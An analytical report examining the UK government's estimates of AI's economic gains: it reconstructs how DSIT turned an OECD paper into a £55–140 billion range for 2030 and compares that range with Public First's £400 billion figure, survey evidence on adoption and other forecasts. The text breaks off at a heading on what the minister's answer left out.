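DSIT based its lower range on a June 2025 working paper by four economists at the OECD. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade. DSIT converted this into £55 billion to £140 billion, although ministers have often credited only the OECD. The economists' summary of the paper carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent the OECD's official views.

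### Time saved, tasks exposed and firms using AI

Filippucci and colleagues multiplied three quantities: how much AI improves performance on a task, what share of tasks it can help with, and what share of firms use it. They did this sector by sector, because AI helps a bank more than a building firm.

Suppose an economy has only two sectors, with accountancy making up a quarter of it and construction the rest. AI can help with 60% of the tasks in accountancy and 20% in construction, and it raises performance on those tasks by 30%. Over ten years, the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points in accountancy and by 10 in construction. Productivity then rises by 7.2% in accountancy (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4) and by 0.6% in construction. For the whole economy, the gain is about 2.3% over the decade, or a little over 0.2% a year.

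The 30% is the economists' assumption. Studies of individual tasks had found gains from around 14% in customer service to 56% in coding, and Filippucci and colleagues averaged the three most precise results. (The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), slides from a talk in Berlin, mentions four results, with the same average.) They called this conservative because researchers may tend to run experiments where AI works especially well. Choosing precise results only partly guards against this, since a very precise experiment can still test a task that is unusually suited to AI.

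They treated the 30% as a gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Someone who finishes a report sooner also frees up a computer and a desk sooner, so the task uses less capital as well as less labour. Labour productivity usually rises by more than total factor productivity, because more productive firms invest in more equipment for each worker. *Miracle or Myth* (2024), an earlier paper by the economists, converted a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in total factor productivity into 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity, about one and a half times as much.

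The government estimated the share of tasks from published exposure scores for the tasks in O*NET, which Public First had also used to produce its own scores. In the most exposed sectors, such as finance, IT and professional services, AI can make 50% to 80% of tasks significantly faster. In farming, mining and construction, the share is about 10% to 30%. The lower figure in each range is for the language models of 2023 alone, and the higher one includes software built on them.

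Britain's estimate is relatively high because the five sectors most exposed to AI make up around 23% of its economy, compared with around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. The estimate for Italy and Japan is only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

The method can also produce a small number. Filippucci and colleagues adapted it from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate was 0.1 points a year. Their much higher figure of 1.3 points is comparable to the 1 to 1.5 points a year that computers and the internet added to American productivity growth in the mid-1990s.

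The multiplication doesn't account for demand. If AI lets lawyers do far more work, someone still has to want the extra legal services, and the OECD slides raise this question. Without enough demand, the sector would need fewer people, and the gain to the economy would depend on what those who left did next.

### What 5% adoption means

DSIT's calculation starts from an adoption rate of 5% in 2024. That seems very low compared with the one in six British businesses that used AI in mid-2025, according to the UK government's January 2026 press release. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of adoption.

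Filippucci and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter only if it used AI regularly in its core business functions. A law firm that reviews all its contracts with AI would count, but one whose partners occasionally draft an email with a chatbot would not. The definition has to be strict because the multiplication gives every adopter the full gain on all of its exposed tasks, so including occasional users would overstate the savings.

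The economists predicted the 5% rather than measuring it directly. They considered British survey data too different from other countries' to use, so they based the prediction on Britain's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries, and on how these relate to adoption in other countries. DSIT then took the number from a chart in their paper. DSIT's footnote describes the adoption rates as "inferred", so they may be slightly off.

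Filippucci and colleagues assumed that AI would spread along an S-curve over the next ten years, as earlier technologies did. They modelled slow adoption on electricity, medium adoption on computers and the internet, and rapid adoption on mobile phones. According to the OECD slides, use of these technologies rose by 23, 40 and 60 percentage points respectively over the comparison period. DSIT's figures for Britain are similar, with AI adoption rising from 5% in 2024 to 30%, 47% or 60% in 2034.

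The mobile phone is a generous comparison for business adoption of AI, because the phone data cover individuals, while the electricity data cover businesses. Buying a phone is a much smaller decision than reorganising a firm's main work around a new tool, so the rapid case assumes that businesses will adopt AI much as consumers adopted phones.

### DSIT's five equations

The OECD economists estimated an average over ten years. To get a figure for 2030, DSIT had to decide how much of the ten-year gain would come in the first six years. It published its method on 28 January 2026, more than two months after ministers began using the result. The method appears in *AI Skills Boost: explainer*, a page about DSIT's programme of free courses.

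The explainer works through the medium case in five steps.

1. **Adoption in 2030.** DSIT assumes that adoption grows by the same percentage every year. To get from 5% to 47% in ten years, it has to grow by about 25% a year. After six years it reaches 5% × (47/5)^0.6 = 19.2%.
2. **Progress towards 2034.** DSIT divides this by adoption in the final year: 19.2% / 47% = 40.8%.
3. **The ten-year gain.** In the medium case AI adds 0.97 points a year to productivity growth. Compounded over ten years, this makes output per worker 10.1% higher in 2034 than it would otherwise be.
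4. **The gain by 2030.** DSIT assumes that the gain arrives in proportion to adoption, so 40.8% of it has arrived by 2030: 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%.
5. **The value in pounds.** The economy produced £2,568 billion of GVA in 2024. Forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, implied growth of about 10.6% by 2030, to £2,840 billion. An extra 4.1% of that is £117 billion.

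(Multiplying the rounded numbers gives £116 billion. DSIT's £117 billion comes from the unrounded ones.)

The £120 billion that Narayan gave Parliament in October 2026 is almost certainly the medium adoption case's £117 billion, rounded. According to UK Parliament, he called it the "central adoption estimate", which fits that case. An updated GVA forecast could also have raised the figure slightly, but the two ends of the range hadn't changed.

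DSIT published the inputs for the other two cases but not the working. Putting those inputs into the same equations reproduces both ends of the range.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Extra productivity growth, points a year | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of 2034 adoption reached by 2030 | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
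| Productivity gain in 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Productivity gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

In the slow case, adoption reaches 5% × (30/5)^0.6 = 14.7% in 2030, which is 48.8% of its final level. The ten-year gain is 4.0%, so the gain by 2030 is 1.9%, and 1.9% of £2,840 billion is £55 billion. In the rapid case, adoption reaches 22.2% in 2030, which is 37.0% of its final level. Multiplying that 37.0% by a ten-year gain of 13.5% gives 5.0%, or £141 billion.

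The medium case is therefore well above the range's midpoint of about £98 billion. "Central" refers to the speed of adoption and doesn't mean that DSIT thought gains above and below £120 billion were equally likely.

The last equation is also only right if people work as many hours as in the forecast, because it turns a percentage gain in output per worker into the same percentage gain in GVA. If AI raised output per worker by 4.1% but total hours fell by 1%, the medium case would give about £88 billion.

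It is also unclear whether the OBR's forecast already included some benefit from AI. If it did, the equations count that benefit twice. The effect on the £2,840 billion baseline would be tiny, but part of the gain attributed to AI would already be in the forecast.

### Why the slow case gets furthest by 2030

The slow case reaches almost half of its final gain by 2030, while the rapid case reaches only 37%, because DSIT divides adoption in 2030 by a different end point in each case. Adoption in 2030 is 14.7% out of an eventual 30% in the slow case, and 22.2% out of an eventual 60% in the rapid case. The rapid case still has higher adoption in 2030 and a larger gain in pounds.

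This narrows the range. If every case had reached 40.8% of its final gain by 2030, as the medium one does, the slow case would give £46 billion and the rapid case £156 billion. The narrowing is not in itself a mistake, because when adoption grows by a constant percentage, a faster rise leaves more of the increase to the last few years.

A better objection to dividing by the end point is that the result isn't zero at the start. In 2024 adoption is 5% in all three cases. For the medium case, dividing 5% by 47% gives 10.6%, so a tenth of the ten-year gain, worth about £28 billion, is counted before any more firms have adopted AI. For the slow case, a sixth of the gain is counted at the start. But the OECD economists were estimating future growth, and whatever AI contributed in 2024 is already part of that year's GVA.

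A stricter calculation would count only the rise in adoption since 2024. In the medium case, adoption increases by 14.2 percentage points by 2030, out of an eventual 42, so 33.8% of the gain would arrive by then instead of 40.8%. This would lower the result from £117 billion to £97 billion.

DSIT's choice of adoption curve also lowers the estimate. Filippucci and colleagues used an S-curve, but DSIT used a curve that grows by a constant percentage, which puts more of the adoption near the end. The table below shows the effect, using a standard S-curve that passes through DSIT's start and end points and would eventually reach 100% of firms.

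| Calculation of extra GVA in 2030 | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |
| Counting only adoption after 2024 | £44 billion | £97 billion | £120 billion |
| S-curve instead of constant percentage growth | £59 billion | £136 billion | £180 billion |
| Both changes | £48 billion | £118 billion | £161 billion |
| The OECD's average growth rate in every year | £67 billion | £169 billion | £223 billion |

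With both changes, the medium case is £118 billion, almost exactly DSIT's figure. The match is partly luck, but it means the central estimate is more reliable than the method used to produce it. The top of the range is less reliable, since the same changes raise it by £20 billion.

The bottom row leaves out adoption and applies the OECD's average rate for six years. DSIT adjusted for adoption because the estimate would otherwise have assumed that AI raises growth as much in 2025, when few firms use it seriously, as in 2034.

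The estimate also depends on the 5% starting point for adoption in 2024, which is a prediction taken from a chart. With DSIT's equations and everything else unchanged, the medium case is £96 billion if adoption that year was 3%, and £134 billion if it was 7%.

### An AI that doesn't improve

DSIT wrote that its range assumes "no significant uplift in AI capabilities". The OECD paper's medium and rapid cases include "expanded AI capabilities", but only through extra software built around unchanged 2023 language models, such as a program that lets a model search a company's files. The paper assumes that if neither the models nor such software could speed up a task, AI will not speed it up until 2034.

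The slow case assumes slower adoption than the medium case and also leaves out the extra software. These two effects can be roughly separated using the published numbers. Adoption rises by 25 points in the slow case and 42 in the medium case, which is 1.7 times as much, but the ten-year productivity gain is about 2.6 times as large in the medium case. The remaining factor of about 1.5 must come mostly from the software, which exposes more tasks to AI. Slow adoption with the extra software would then give about £84 billion in 2030 instead of £55 billion.

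The medium and rapid cases assume the same software, and between them the gain grows almost exactly in line with adoption (1.33 times, against 1.31). So the bottom of the government's range is a case in which firms adopt AI slowly and the software around it also fails to develop. That combination is possible, since developers have less reason to write software for customers who aren't buying, but calling it "slow" understates how pessimistic it is.

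Holding AI at its 2023 level probably makes the whole range too low, other things being equal. Better models could increase the share of tasks that AI can help with, the gain on each task, or both. The OECD method multiplies these quantities, so an increase in either raises the estimate in proportion. If AI improved performance by 45% on each of these tasks instead of 30%, the medium case would rise from £117 billion to about £176 billion. Firms might also adopt more capable AI sooner, which would raise the estimate further.

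The assumption is practical because economists can measure what existing models do but can only guess about future ones. It also makes the range narrower than the real uncertainty, because the three cases vary the speed of adoption and the software but all use the same 30%. The medium case would give £55 billion, the same as DSIT's slow case, with the 14% that researchers found in customer service, and £219 billion with the 56% found in coding. Neither percentage is a sensible average for the whole economy, but the average could easily be 20% or 40%, and the range of £55 billion to £140 billion doesn't account for that variation.

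### How ministers restated the range

DSIT's explainer called the estimate "highly uncertain" and gave both ends of the range. Other official statements weren't always so complete.

| Date | Where | Amount | Year | Caveat or source for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd's answer | £55–140 billion | In 2030 | None |
| 28 January 2026 | DSIT's explainer | £55–140 billion | In 2030 | "Highly uncertain", with the full method |
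| 28 January 2026 | DSIT's press release | "Up to £140 billion" a year | None given | None |
| 8 June 2026 | Government paper on AI adoption | £55–140 billion | By 2030 | Footnote to the explainer |
| 8 June 2026 | Rachel Reeves's speech | "Up to £140 billion" | By 2035 | None |
| 26 October 2026 | Narayan's answer | £55–140 billion, centrally £120 billion | In 2030 | "Hugely uncertain" |

According to UK Parliament's record, Lloyd's answer didn't mention that DSIT had converted the OECD's estimate into pounds. A peer who looked up the OECD paper wouldn't have found DSIT's equations in it.

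The explainer came out on the same day as the January press release, so readers could have found the calculation then, but it was on a page about training courses. The release's "up to £140 billion" is the estimate for the rapid case, in which AI spreads through firms' core work roughly as fast as mobile phones spread among people.

The explainer also gives a much smaller estimate for the training itself. DSIT assumed that the courses would raise each worker's output by 1%. An average worker produces about £77,000 of GVA a year, so training 10 million people would add over £7.5 billion a year. DSIT described the 1% as cautious and the result as highly uncertain. The press release announcing the training instead used the £140 billion figure, which is the most that AI adoption across the whole economy might add.

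The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) is better because it gives the whole range and refers readers to the explainer for the method. It accompanied the AI Adoption Summit, which techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) dates to 8 June.

At that summit Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, gave a different version. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, she said the OECD's estimate "can mean up to £140 billion of additional economic output by 2035". She had just said that the productivity gain would come over the next decade, so perhaps whoever drafted the speech took the 2030 figure and dated it to the end of that decade.

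Moving the date by five years changes the claim substantially, because most of the gain in DSIT's model comes after 2030. The explainer gives the gains for 2034 only as percentages. If the economy kept growing at DSIT's baseline rate, it would produce about £3,040 billion in 2034 without AI. AI would then add about £121 billion in the slow case, £308 billion in the medium case and £409 billion in the rapid case. "Up to £140 billion by 2035" is less than half of the medium case and only a little more than the slow one. In making the case for AI, Reeves probably understated her government's highest estimate by more than £250 billion.

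Most of the restatements also dropped the word "annual" from the productivity figure. DSIT wrote that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to "annual" labour productivity growth over the next decade, while Lloyd and Narayan wrote only "productivity growth". An economist would understand that the gain recurs every year, but someone who took it for a single increase of 1.3% would get £37 billion in 2030, about £100 billion less than the government's estimate.

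Narayan's answer restored the warning about uncertainty and was the only one of these statements to include a central figure. It attributed the gain to "AI adoption and data investment", while DSIT and Lloyd had given the same range but attributed it to AI adoption alone. None of the five equations includes investment in data.

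## Why the two estimates differ and how they compare with the evidence

Public First's £400 billion figure is 3.4 times the £117 billion in DSIT's medium case. Both calculations start with scores for how many of O*NET's job tasks AI can speed up, but they share little after that.

| | Public First for Google | DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Value", probably extra output in one year | GVA in 2030 |
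| Gain on a task that AI can help with | Time at least halved, as the test for counting a task | 30% |
| Speed of adoption | Full effect after 10 to 20 years, with no published curve | 15% to 22% of firms by 2030 |
| AI capability | Not stated | Language models of 2023, with extra software in the medium and rapid cases |
| Range | None | £55 billion to £140 billion |

The difference between GDP and GVA explains the least of the gap between the two estimates. If Public First meant GDP, its figure converts to about £360 billion of GVA, which is still three times the central estimate.

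The two estimates also cover more similar technology than their wording suggests. Public First wrote about generative AI and DSIT about "AI adoption", but the task scores DSIT used are for language models. DSIT's estimate, like Public First's, therefore leaves out most of the value of other kinds of AI, such as software that detects fraud.

### An earlier gain or a larger one

Neither Public First nor DSIT has published a comparison of the two figures, but the inputs in DSIT's explainer allow a rough one. Public First's £400 billion is 14% of DSIT's £2,840 billion baseline for 2030. In DSIT's rapid case, AI makes output per worker 13.5% higher by 2034. If that whole gain arrived four years early, it would be worth about £383 billion in 2030, almost as much as Public First's figure.

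| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's estimate for 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |
| If the full ten-year gain arrived by 2030 | £114 billion | £287 billion | £383 billion |
| Still missing from £400 billion | £286 billion | £113 billion | £17 billion |
| Share of the gap that timing explains | 17% | 60% | 93% |

Much of the gap may therefore be due to when the gain arrives. In the medium case, timing accounts for £170 billion of the £283 billion difference between the two figures. Someone who accepts the rapid case could say that Public First was about right on the size of the gain but wrong about when it would arrive.

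Another explanation fits the same numbers equally well, which is that the two estimates differ in the gain per task and could agree completely on timing. Public First counted a task if AI could at least halve the time it takes, and a worker who needs half the time can do twice as much, a gain of 100%. If DSIT's medium case used a gain of 100% per task instead of 30%, with adoption unchanged, it would come to £390 billion in 2030.

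Public First published neither its adoption curve nor the time saving it assumed, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If AI takes twenty years to have its full effect, which is the longest time in Public First's range, the firm expected a far larger final gain than DSIT did in any of its cases. DSIT's ten-year gain isn't final either, because 40% to 70% of firms in its cases still haven't adopted AI in 2034.

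Higher adoption alone could also close the gap. With the OECD economists' gain per task and their assumption of expanded software, reaching £400 billion in 2030 would require about 63% of British firms to use AI regularly in their core functions by then. In DSIT's rapid case, adoption reaches 60% in 2034.

### How many firms use AI

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of British businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023. That is already well above the 15% to 22% that DSIT expects in 2030, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The ONS counts a firm that uses a single AI tool for anything, while the OECD economists meant to count only firms that use AI systematically in their main work.

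If 35% of firms were getting a 30% gain on every task AI can help with, output per worker would already be about 7% higher than in 2024, assuming the same proportions as in the medium case. That would be worth roughly £190 billion a year, but no increase of that size has happened.

Other surveys give very different rates:

- Technopolis, a research consultancy, and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 businesses for DSIT between February and May 2025 and found that 16% used AI.
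- The British Chambers of Commerce and the IT company Atos found 54% in research from March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026).
- Skills England's *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*, a press release from June 2026, says that around 44% of workplaces use AI every day.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The ONS gives the British figure from this research as 71%.

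Some of the increase is real growth, because the Chambers' own figure was 35% a year earlier. Much of the rest comes from whom the researchers asked and what they asked about. An executive answering for a whole company will count any AI tool used anywhere in it, while questions about particular workers or business functions produce lower rates, as the ONS points out. The Chambers' figure may also be high because firms with an interest in AI were more willing to answer. Firm size can't explain it, since large firms use AI more than small ones and about 94% of the Chambers' respondents were small or medium-sized.

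DSIT's model depends on how many firms use AI deeply. The ONS first asked about this in June 2026, and only 10% of the firms using AI said they used it extensively. Since 35% of firms used AI, that is 3.5% of all firms, whereas DSIT's curves show adoption at 7% to 8% in 2026.

The 3.5% is uncertain because the question is new and many large firms weren't sure of the answer. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) started its own model of AI's effect on Britain from 8%. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* explains that it chose this number because that share of firms told the ONS in March 2026 that they used machine learning to process data, which usually means that AI is part of how the firm operates. Among firms with at least ten employees, the ONS put the share at 12% in June. DSIT's path runs between these measures, so its starting point of 5% in 2024 now looks reasonable, perhaps slightly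 high.

Officials may soon have better evidence than a prediction. Three days after Narayan's answer, the government published a second survey of 3,503 businesses. The survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), has a separate chapter on "intensive adopters".

Shallow use grew from 12% to 35% in two and three quarter years, or about 48% a year, compared with 25% a year for deep use in DSIT's medium case. If extensive use grew from 3.5% at the same 48% rate, it would reach about 17% in mid-2030, between DSIT's slow and medium cases. To reach the 63% needed for £400 billion by then, extensive use would have to double every year.

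So far there is little sign that firms using AI are using it more extensively. The average number of AI technologies they use rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. But counting firms misses some of the gain. In the ONS's figures, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education, far more than the share of firms that use it. Some of these employees use AI without their employer having adopted it, and the OECD method doesn't count the time they save, for example by drafting letters with a chatbot.

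### Better AI than the model assumes

The evidence on capability favours a higher estimate, because DSIT based its range on 2023 models and those of late 2026 are far better. Forecasts of AI's effect in 2030 should no longer be based on what chatbots could do in 2023.

BCG had the same difficulty with much newer data. In *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right*, Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues (2026) admit that the gains they estimate for coding and the software industry may seem modest given the tools already on sale. The estimates use results companies had already achieved, and those companies had not yet had time to benefit fully from "the rapid advances since the start of 2026".

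Better AI could plausibly bring the estimate from the government's model close to £400 billion. The medium case would reach £396 billion if the gain per task doubled to 60%, AI helped with a quarter more tasks, and adoption in 2030 rose from 19% to 26% of firms. None of these changes is outlandish on its own, but all of them would have to affect ordinary businesses within four years.

The sectors that matter most have less room for an increase in the share of tasks AI can help with. In finance, IT and professional services, that share is already up to 80%, and from 80% it can rise by a quarter at most. Construction and farming have more room, but much of the remaining work is physical. Most of any increase in the total benefit would have to come from bigger gains on tasks that AI can already help with.

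Firms are also slow to use the AI that is available. Ruparel and colleagues report that 85% of firms using AI use it to process or write text, and only 7% use agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own. These figures come from DSIT research in 2025, so the one for agentic AI is probably too low by now. The obstacles firms most often reported to the ONS were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise. More capable models may make it easier to find a use and reduce the expertise needed, since they can do more kinds of work with less expert handling, but firms still have to reorganise their work around them.

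### Productivity and investment so far

British GDP rose by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth in over two years, and the ONS named AI and cloud computing firms among the drivers (Young, 2026, *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter*). Those firms sell AI and computing, whereas Public First and DSIT were both estimating what everyone else would gain by using AI. A boom in data centres could raise GDP without making law firms, for example, more productive.

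In *AI and growth*, the economist Tera Allas (2026) examined AI's part in the recovery of business investment, which grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, compared with 0.5% a year in the two years before. Official statistics don't have a separate category for AI spending, so Allas divided investment into 620 combinations of industry and type of asset and judged how likely each was to involve AI. For example, she rated software as "probably" AI-related when bought by a computer programming company and "possibly" AI-related when bought by firms in other industries. She rated lorries as "unlikely" to be AI-related in every industry.

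| Category | Growth a year, 2022–25 | Share of the increase in investment |
|---|---|---|
| Probably AI-related | 13.7% | About 13% |
| Possibly AI-related | 6.4% | About two thirds |
| Unlikely to be AI-related | 0.6% | The rest |

These shares exclude housing. AI could account for a small part of the increase or most of it, depending on how much of the large middle category is due to AI. Even the "probably" category includes investment that has nothing to do with AI, and it made up only 2.6% of non-housing investment in 2025. Allas concluded that it was premature to say AI was driving the recovery "in a major way", and found little evidence that AI had raised economy-wide productivity.

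That is compatible with the government's estimate. In DSIT's medium case, the rise in adoption between 2024 and 2026 adds only about 0.6% to output per worker, or £16 billion a year. Productivity statistics move by that much for many reasons, so nobody could confidently identify the effect in them.

The £400 billion figure does much worse on this test. Public First assumed that AI's effect takes 10 to 20 years to arrive in full. If the effect has followed a standard S-curve since 2022, a gain of £400 billion in 2030 would require a gain of between £73 billion and £121 billion in 2026, depending on the number of years. That's roughly 3% to 5% of the economy, which should be visible by now. Public First may have used a different curve, but one that delayed more of the gain would need an even steeper rise in the next four years.

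The gains might be late because firms need time to adapt. When firms adopted computers, they first spent years and a lot of money on training and reorganisation, and productivity rose only afterwards, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. BCG's team thinks something similar is happening with AI, and its article reports no clear link so far between AI use and productivity growth in Britain. Such a delay is compatible with a large gain eventually, but it makes £400 billion by 2030 harder to reach.

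Executives' expectations are closer to DSIT's. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years, but on average executives expected it to add 1.4% over the next three. DSIT's equations imply a rise of 0.7% between 2026 and 2029 in the slow case, 1.6% in the medium case and 2.0% in the rapid case. The executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so they may not be the best judges of its future effects.

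They also expected output to rise by only 0.8%, because they planned to employ 0.7% fewer people. If only 0.8 of every 1.4 points of DSIT's productivity gain became extra output, the central estimate would fall from £117 billion to about £67 billion. This figure is pessimistic, because people who leave one firm often find work at another. Among firms that use AI to improve their operations, 6% told the ONS that AI had reduced their headcount, 1% said it had increased it, and 63% reported no change.

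### Other forecasts for Britain

BCG's headline figure of £1 trillion is the total gain over ten years, from 2027 to 2036, so it is much smaller per year than Public First's £400 billion. BCG's lowest scenario also comes to £400 billion, but that figure is unrelated to Public First's.

BCG's adoption curve allows a rough conversion of its ten-year total into yearly figures. Adoption starts at 8% of firms in 2026 and reaches about 29% in 2030 and 76% in 2036. By 2030, 31% of the total rise has happened, so BCG's method counts 31% of the full gain for that year. The percentages for all ten years add up to 5.1 years of the full gain. A total of £1 trillion therefore means about £195 billion in 2036 and £61 billion in 2030. The 2030 amount is less than a sixth of Public First's figure.

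BCG used much the same multiplication as the OECD economists, but with different inputs. It took exposure scores from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. To estimate how much AI improves work, it reviewed over 175 sources, including its own client projects, and accepted 90 results. Where it had no good evidence for a sector, it assumed a gain of 15%, half the OECD figure. In the lowest scenario, all 19 sectors in the model use off-the-shelf tools, though not every firm does. In the highest, 12 sectors also redesign their work around specialised AI, and six of them, including finance, IT and professional services, account for most of the additional gain.

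The natural comparison for Public First's Google report is its report for Microsoft, which probably dates from 2024. In the Microsoft report, Public First estimates £550 billion by 2035, about a third more than DSIT's rapid case implies for 2034. It attributes this sum to "cloud and AI" in one place and to AI alone in another, while the method note covers only generative AI. Public First calls the figure a "plausible central estimate" that depends on the right policies.

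The Learning and Work Institute, which researches skills and employment, estimates a much lower net gain of up to £80 billion by 2035 (Grant, 2026, *Building an AI-ready workforce*). According to Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026), the institute modelled the figure with the Rigby Foundation, and it corresponds to a productivity rise of around 2.3% in the central scenario. Even DSIT's slow case has a larger rise, 4.0%, one year earlier. The institute's figure also depends on training workers thoroughly, so pessimism about skills doesn't explain why it is low.

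The accountancy and consulting firm EY expects AI to add £50 billion by 2030, just under the bottom of the government's range. *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment* (Ingham, 2026) reports that EY also raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 0.9% because of spending on AI. EY therefore appears optimistic about AI investment while still expecting a modest gain by 2030.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate, 0.1 percentage points a year, is the lowest. It was for the United States, but Britain has a similar share of finance and other exposed industries. Under DSIT's equations and the medium case's timing, it would be worth about £12 billion to Britain in 2030.

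The table shows the forecasts for the same year where their methods allow it. The amounts for BCG, Acemoglu and the Microsoft report are approximate conversions, and the other amounts for 2030 are as published.

| Forecast | Funder | Published | Method | Headline figure | Gain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Academic research | 2024 | Tasks × gain × adoption, for the US | 0.1 points a year for a decade | £12 billion |
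| BCG, lowest scenario | BCG | June 2026 | Tasks × gain × adoption, with off-the-shelf tools | £400 billion in total, 2027–36 | £24 billion |
| EY | EY | December 2026 | Economic forecast | £50 billion by 2030 | £50 billion |
| BCG, highest scenario | BCG | June 2026 | As above, with specialised AI in twelve sectors | £1 trillion in total, 2027–36 | £61 billion |
| Learning and Work Institute | The institute, with the Rigby Foundation | September 2026 | Model of AI adoption and workforce skills | Up to £80 billion by 2035 | No yearly path |
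| DSIT, central | UK government | January 2026 | OECD growth rates, adjusted for adoption | £120 billion in 2030 | £120 billion |
| Public First | Microsoft | Probably 2024 | Task scores from GPT-4, 20-year S-curve | £550 billion by 2035 | £196 billion |
| Public First | Google | July 2023 | Task scores from a language model, 10 to 20 years | Over £400 billion by 2030 | £400 billion |

Public First produced the two highest estimates, both for companies that sell AI, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But BCG and EY also earn money from advising companies on AI, and their figures are well below the government's. Public First's two estimates also differ by a factor of two, although both clients had similar interests. The estimates' age may matter as much as their funding. The two highest are among the oldest, from a time when researchers had a few striking experiments and almost no data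 on how firms used AI.

### Why the results range so widely

Most of these forecasters multiplied several uncertain numbers together, which compounds the errors. Suppose a model multiplies four such numbers: the share of tasks, the gain per task, adoption, and the conversion into labour productivity. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.5, the highest possible result is about 25 times the lowest. Public First's £400 billion is about 33 times Acemoglu's £12 billion.

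The gain per task is the hardest figure to estimate. For simple office work such as email and scheduling, BCG found results from 2.5% to 45.9% and used the average of 15%. Economists can therefore cite real experiments for very different estimates. BCG's totals are low even though it took the upper limit when a single source gave a range.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as an effect of AI. The OECD economists and BCG left out new products and new industries, and BCG thinks this makes its estimates conservative. Public First named new products as one of AI's benefits in its report for Microsoft, but the published steps don't calculate their effect separately. Filippucci and colleagues note that some economists expect even faster and accelerating growth if AI comes to match people at all mental work. That would be a different kind of change from the spread of office software, and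 none of the British forecasts in the table covers it.

The choice of 2030 makes the disagreement worse, because most of the models have adoption rising steeply around then. A one-year delay in adoption would cut DSIT's central estimate from £117 billion to about £94 billion, with nothing else about AI or the economy changed. Once adoption levels off, a year's delay will matter much less.

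## The minister's answer and the reaction to it

On 9 October 2026, Ben Spencer asked what evidence lay behind the Action Plan's statement that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, and whether the business secretary would publish "the underlying analysis". Kanishka Narayan replied 17 days later in six sentences, which UK Parliament published with the question.

### Narayan's six sentences

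Narayan began by writing that the figure "was drawn from" a publicly available 2023 report that Google commissioned and Public First produced. This is accurate, and it includes Google's role, which the Action Plan's footnote omits. That role was already public, though no minister had put it on record before. Enterprise Nation's *AI could boost UK economy by £400bn, says Google*, an article on the 2023 report, told small businesses that Google had commissioned the data from Public First, and Williams credited the report to Google alone.

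Clifford, his team or an official most likely added the £400 billion figure while writing the plan. The words "drawn from" don't show who chose it, but it probably wasn't Peter Kyle. When Kyle commissioned the plan in July 2024, he relied on the IMF for AI's economic effect in his statement to MPs, according to UK Parliament.

Narayan's second sentence, "The underlying analysis is already publicly available," is only partly true. Public First has published a six-point method note, but not the step that converts a share of tasks into a sum in pounds, so readers can't follow the calculation. The government may have had nothing more to publish, since the model presumably belongs to Public First or Google. In that case, a complete answer would have been that officials had seen only the published report. Narayan didn't say whether anyone in government had asked for the rest, which would make a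 good follow-up question.

He added that the government had "since made a more recent assessment", but Baroness Lloyd had given the Lords the same range eleven months earlier, and the OECD paper behind it was 16 months old. Spencer had asked to see the analysis behind one number, and Narayan gave him a different, better documented one. He didn't tell Spencer where to find the method or mention DSIT's explainer, which sets out all five equations.

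The fourth sentence gave the gain in productivity growth as 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, which matches the OECD paper. But on 16 March 2026 Lloyd, answering for the business department, had told the Lords that an OECD paper put the gain at 1.4 to 2.7 points a year, and that DSIT's analysts had estimated this as equivalent to £55 billion to £140 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Small Businesses* (2026). These two ranges are inconsistent. With DSIT's equations and its slow and rapid adoption paths, a gain of 1.4 to 2.7 points a year would be worth about £207 billion to £321 billion in 2030. Lloyd's answers of November 2025 and April 2026 both give 0.4 to 1.3 points, so the 1.4 to 2.7 in the March answer was almost certainly a mistake.

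Narayan then called the estimates in the government's own range "hugely uncertain", but he attached no such warning to the £400 billion figure. A quick reader might think the older figure is firmer, although it has no range and no complete method. Narayan didn't vouch for it either, writing only that Public First had "estimated" what AI "could" create.

The central estimate of £120 billion, given in the last sentence, probably did the most to make the answer newsworthy. Readers could easily see that it was less than a third of £400 billion, while the range of £55 billion to £140 billion was harder to compare with a single number.

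### What he left out

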